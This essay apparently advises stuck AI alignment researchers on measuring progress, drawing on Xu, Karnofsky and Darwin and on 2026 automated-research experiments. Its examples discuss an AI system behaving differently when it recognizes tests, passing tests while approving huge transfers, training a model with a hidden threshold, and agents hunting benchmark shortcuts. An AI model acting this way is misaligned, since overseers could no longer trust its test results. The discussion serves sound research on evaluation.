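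Xu still leaves room for slow thinking. When a general rule treats two cases differently for no clear reason, he is happy for the researcher to go away and think about examples until their intuition sharpens. He also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on how people solve major problems over years or decades. Along the way, they solve simplified cases, discover that their method depends on a certain property, and find counterexamples that lack it. Many of these steps are publishable papers, so even when a problem takes ten years, researchers can have results to show before it is solved.

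According to MIRI's field guide, meaningful progress seems very difficult when researchers measure themselves by objective external metrics, and much easier when their own taste drives them. MIRI recommends that they optimize for their own understanding because the feedback is faster. A researcher can find out today whether they can work through a case, but may wait a year to find out whether the field cares.

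MIRI's advice is closer to Xu's than it first appears, because anyone who follows its routine of tightening loose claims will usually have something to show by the end of the week. The weakness is in relying on a feeling of understanding to judge your progress, since people misjudge how well they understand things.

Xu says unguided exploration is seldom very useful. One reader replied that Xu's advice would have ruled out some of the best science ever done, pointing out that Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* largely for fun and that Faraday kept playing with candles to see what else they would do. The reader also quoted the physicist Peter Higgs, who believed no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough.

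The reader's main example is Darwin, who spent about a year and a half trying to work out why species change after he noticed that they do. A few months in, he saw that breeders change animals by choosing which ones reproduce. He then spent about another year reading, writing and talking to breeders before he saw, shortly after reading Malthus, how the same selection could happen in nature. The reader doesn't think Darwin was making obvious, concrete progress during that year, when he was mostly holding on to his confusion.

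Xu and this reader agree on quite a lot. The reader thinks units of progress would be nice to aim for, and Xu says he is describing only one way of doing one kind of research. They disagree about whether understanding can grow for weeks without producing anything someone else could check. If it can, a researcher with nothing to show may be doing well; otherwise, they should change what they are doing.

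Darwin's case shows at most that a long quiet period can come before a great idea. It doesn't show how often quiet periods end that way, because people who stayed confused for a year and never found an answer don't become examples. Estimating that requires knowing how common quiet periods are in both successful and unsuccessful projects. In an invented example, 20 of 100 research projects eventually succeed, and a month with nothing to show occurs in 40% of the successful projects and 80% of the others.

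| | Projects with a month like this | Projects without one |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually succeed | 8 | 12 |
| Never succeed | 64 | 16 |
| Share that succeed | 11% | 43% |

Under these assumptions, an empty month is a bad sign, even though eight good projects had one. If empty months were equally common in both groups, the researcher could learn nothing from one. Darwin's example adds one more project to the eight but doesn't help establish the 64.

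To estimate the real rates, someone could ask a large group of researchers to keep dated notes and record every Friday whether they had a new case, counterexample or algorithm. Years later, judges who hadn't seen the notes would decide which projects had succeeded. A quicker study could test whether understanding can grow while a researcher writes nothing down. A colleague would prepare ten toy cases with known answers, and each researcher would try five before two weeks of quiet thinking and the other five afterwards. If they reliably did better on the later five, something had improved. Half the researchers should get the two sets in the opposite order, in case one set is easier.

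A stuck researcher should probably follow Xu and treat the reader's objection as a reason not to panic. Darwin also had more to work with than the story suggests. His insight about breeders would have counted as a unit of progress, and he kept collecting new facts from animal breeders, while someone rereading their own draft for the fourth time gets no new facts.

### Lowering the standard, or stopping

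Researchers can spend too long on a question even while they are still learning from it. In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky gives advice for investigations that seem endless, based mainly on his years at GiveWell. When a GiveWell report stalled on a difficult question, he would ask whether its author would rather spend another 100 hours on the question or write a few sentences giving their best guess and list the question under "questions for further investigation". Sometimes spending the 100 hours was the right choice.

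He suggests aiming for the easiest standard that would still be worth reaching. He judges a report by how many hours a critic would need to show that its conclusion is badly wrong or much less certain than it claims. A reasonably smart critic who doesn't know the subject will need more hours than an expert, and so is easier to satisfy. GiveWell did much better with donors once such a critic would have needed at least ten hours or so to find a flaw that serious in its work. An alignment researcher could apply this test by giving a draft to a colleague for an hour. If the colleague finds a fatal flaw in ten minutes, there was no point in polishing the draft.

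Karnofsky also recommends re-estimating the finishing date from the actual pace so far. For example, someone who has spent three weeks on two of ten subquestions is on course for another twelve weeks, and should cut the project down at that point. He treats an early deadline mainly as a date by which to set a better one. When the schedule slips, he firmly opposes a heroic effort to catch up, because the plan may have been impossible from the start. A task that seems frightening may also be a bad idea that needs rethinking. His own target is to make at least a little progress on 95% of days and in 100% of weeks.

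He doesn't expect those days to look productive. When he drafts a 15-page document, he often spends four hours failing to write the first paragraph, then about four more writing the last 14 pages. He advises against getting into a flow state, because writers who keep interrupting themselves have more chances to notice that the plan no longer makes sense. A manager or friend can interrupt them more effectively than they can interrupt themselves.

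Some of this advice transfers badly to conceptual problems. When Karnofsky can't defend "these are the best charities", he can switch to "these are the best by the following imperfect criteria", which still helps donors. But someone who can't say how to tell whether the diamond is in the vault might switch to asking how often the cameras agree. That question is easier to answer, but it may no longer have anything to do with the problem. A researcher who changes the question should write the old one next to it, with a sentence on why the new one still matters. Karnofsky says that these vices help people who are already too thorough, and that he would give the average person very different advice.

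### Four things to look for after a draft

These sources suggest a simple test. Before starting a draft, the researcher writes two or three lines saying what they currently believe about the problem and what they would try next. After finishing, they look for at least one of the following:

- A changed belief. They can write down what they thought before and what they think now, and the two sentences disagree.
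- A new case. They have a specific situation that they hadn't considered, and their earlier idea gives a wrong answer or no answer in it.
- A dropped assumption. They can state something that they were relying on and no longer accept.
- A next action. They can do it this week, it wasn't on the earlier list, and at least one possible result would make them change the draft.

The next action has to meet a condition because anyone can end a draft with "read more about this". The lines written before the draft matter because people easily forget what they used to think. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took a similar precaution with AI agents that invent training methods. Each agent had to describe and justify its method in a short paper before it trained anything. The experimenters' system then froze the paper so that the agent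 couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result.

Nobody appears to have validated this test, and it will sometimes be wrong. Darwin might have failed it in some months. Authors can also persuade themselves that a trivial change of emphasis is a changed belief, so it's better to have a colleague compare the lines written before the draft with the list written after it. One failure means very little, but if two or three drafts on the same problem all fail, it would be sensible to do something other than write another.

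### Two drafts about testing an AI system

Both of these drafts are invented. Two researchers are working on the same question: if an AI system behaves well in tests, how can people know that it will behave well after release? Beforehand, each of them writes, "It might behave differently when it recognizes a test, so we need tests it can't recognize. I don't know what to try next." The draft by one of them reads:

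> The central difficulty is that a system's conduct may be frame-dependent. A system has *frame integrity* when its dispositions remain stable across observational contexts. Testing before release presupposes frame integrity but cannot establish it. We need a principled account of how frame integrity arises and how to verify it.

The other researcher writes:

> I've been assuming we'd be fine if the system couldn't recognize a test. But say it approves bank transfers, and we only test it on ones under $1,000. If it can't recognize a test but approves anything over $1 million, no matter who is asking, it will still pass every test. And if we sample real transfers instead, the huge ones might be 1 in 10,000, so 500 tests would probably miss them.

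The draft about frame integrity is more polished and would probably impress more people at a glance. But if the new term is replaced with its definition, only three claims remain: the system might behave differently in tests, testing can't rule this out, and we need to understand how to rule it out. Its author believed all of this at the beginning. The draft adds no new case, and "develop an account of frame integrity" only restates the original question.

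New terms aren't always a bad sign. When Christiano and colleagues named ontology identification, they had also found a narrower problem. A term is harmless if removing it leaves a sentence the author couldn't have written a week earlier.

The draft about the bank meets every criterion. Its author used to think that hiding the test was enough and now thinks it isn't. The system that approves huge transfers is a new case, and it shows that a system can behave differently in a test without recognizing it. The author was also right about the 500 tests. The chance that all of them miss a one-in-10,000 event is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 95%, yet a bank that handles 200,000 transfers a day would see about 20 huge ones. Next, the author can list the ways in which real transfers differ from test transfers, then run simulated tests on the largest difference, for example by checking whether the system approves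 a million-dollar transfer to a stranger.

This doesn't solve the original problem, because a system that recognizes tests could still pass them all. The idea isn't new to the field either, since engineers have long known that tests can miss rare inputs. The test of progress only measures whether this researcher's own thinking has advanced, which has to happen before a stuck researcher can contribute anything.

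### What to do instead of another draft

The author of the frame-integrity draft has several options, and the best one depends on what the draft is missing.

The piece has no examples, so a toy case is probably the place to start. The system could see one number, the size of a transfer, and answer yes or no. The author would then write a rule that behaves well on every tested number and badly on an untested one. This takes about five minutes and leads almost directly to the discovery in the bank draft.

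They could also attempt a proof, even if they expect it to fail. A natural claim would be "if the system can't distinguish tests from real use, it misbehaves equally often in both". To prove it, they would have to assume that the test cases are a fair sample of the real ones, which the claim doesn't guarantee. Xu recommends knowing exactly what kind of object you are looking for, and a proof of a stated claim is a good example. He also asks researchers for some courage when the calculation gets ugly, and admires a story about von Neumann, who would recognize a horrible infinite series in the middle of a search for a counterexample and cheerfully keep computing.

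An experiment makes sense when people disagree about what a system would do. The author could train a small model to approve suspicious transfers only above a secret threshold, then see whether a colleague can find the fault with 500 tests. If several next steps look equally good, Xu would try a little of each before pursuing one in depth, in case the first is a dead end.

If every colleague accepts the term "frame integrity" without question, the author needs a different listener, such as a bank's fraud investigator, who has never heard the term and would immediately ask for an example. The investigator also knows how thieves behave when an auditor is present. Someone who has already explained the problem twice in nearly the same words would do better to take a break.

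The researcher can also drop the problem. This is easier to justify when they can't name a decision that depends on the answer, or when they have tried a toy case, a proof and a new listener without making progress. Karnofsky's list of unanswered questions is useful here, because a paragraph with the question, a best guess and the failed attempts gives somebody else a place to start. It also lets the researcher stop without pretending to have solved it.

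### What AI tools have changed by 2026

Clear, well-organized prose used to be some evidence that its author had worked the idea out, because the author had to find all the words. A chatbot can now produce the frame-integrity draft in seconds. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents wrote a short paper on each of 1,601 methods before anyone knew whether the method worked. Each paper had an abstract, a motivation, a training objective and at least five references. Researchers should therefore give even less weight than before to how well a draft reads, including their own drafts if a model helped write them. The before-and-after lines are still informative, as long as the researcher writes them without help.

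Meanwhile, some tests have become cheaper. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Anthropic announced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

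When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also looked for shortcuts, such as noticing that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct.

Their notes on how the agents worked are more relevant to writing. In early trials, the researchers had a model generate a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents that worked from it did much worse. Many ideas that "sound principled in the abstract" didn't work. Agents also did better without a fixed workflow, because they could run a quick, small test of an uncertain premise before committing to the full plan. These are impressions from development that the researchers didn't confirm at full scale, but they support testing an idea before writing about it at length.

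Human ideas had similar trouble in an experiment that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026. They gave 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose ways of reducing problems such as deception and sycophancy. The 30 ideas covered seven problems, and for three of these, no idea improved the safety score while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The scoring was strict: a method got zero unless it improved all of the three to five benchmarks for its problem. On all seven problems, the best method from the AI agents beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150. That difference is a good argument for testing early, since it suggests how much people lose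 when they have to get an idea right before testing it.

Each method took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at roughly $4 an hour, not counting the processor, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Even at the $22 an hour from the April experiment, an eight-hour day of agent work costs $176, about as much as 70 minutes of a researcher's time. A 40-hour week of writing at $150 an hour would cost $6,000. The researcher also has to set up the experiment and check the results, so the real difference is smaller. Still, anyone planning to spend another week writing about whether a training method would work should consider running it instead.

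This applies only when someone can measure success. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had public benchmarks, and they name ELK as an example of a problem that is hard to supervise. They cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people may not notice the systems' mistakes. An agent could already test the bank draft by training a model with a hidden threshold, but it couldn't test the frame-integrity draft because the author hasn't said what to measure.

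Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. If they are right, a draft that specifies exactly what would count as success is more useful than it used to be.

Quick experiments can take the place of progress too. In the comment that featured *The Wicked Problem Experience* on LessWrong, one reader gives the opinion that much of the work done in the world comes from question substitution and the streetlight effect (searching where the light is good instead of where you dropped your keys). The temptation is obvious when an agent can raise a benchmark score overnight. Someone who cares about hidden misbehavior could spend a month improving the detection of thresholds in bank transfers because the score keeps going up. Before starting the agents, they should write down which result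 would change their mind about the original question, and choose a different experiment if they can't think of one.
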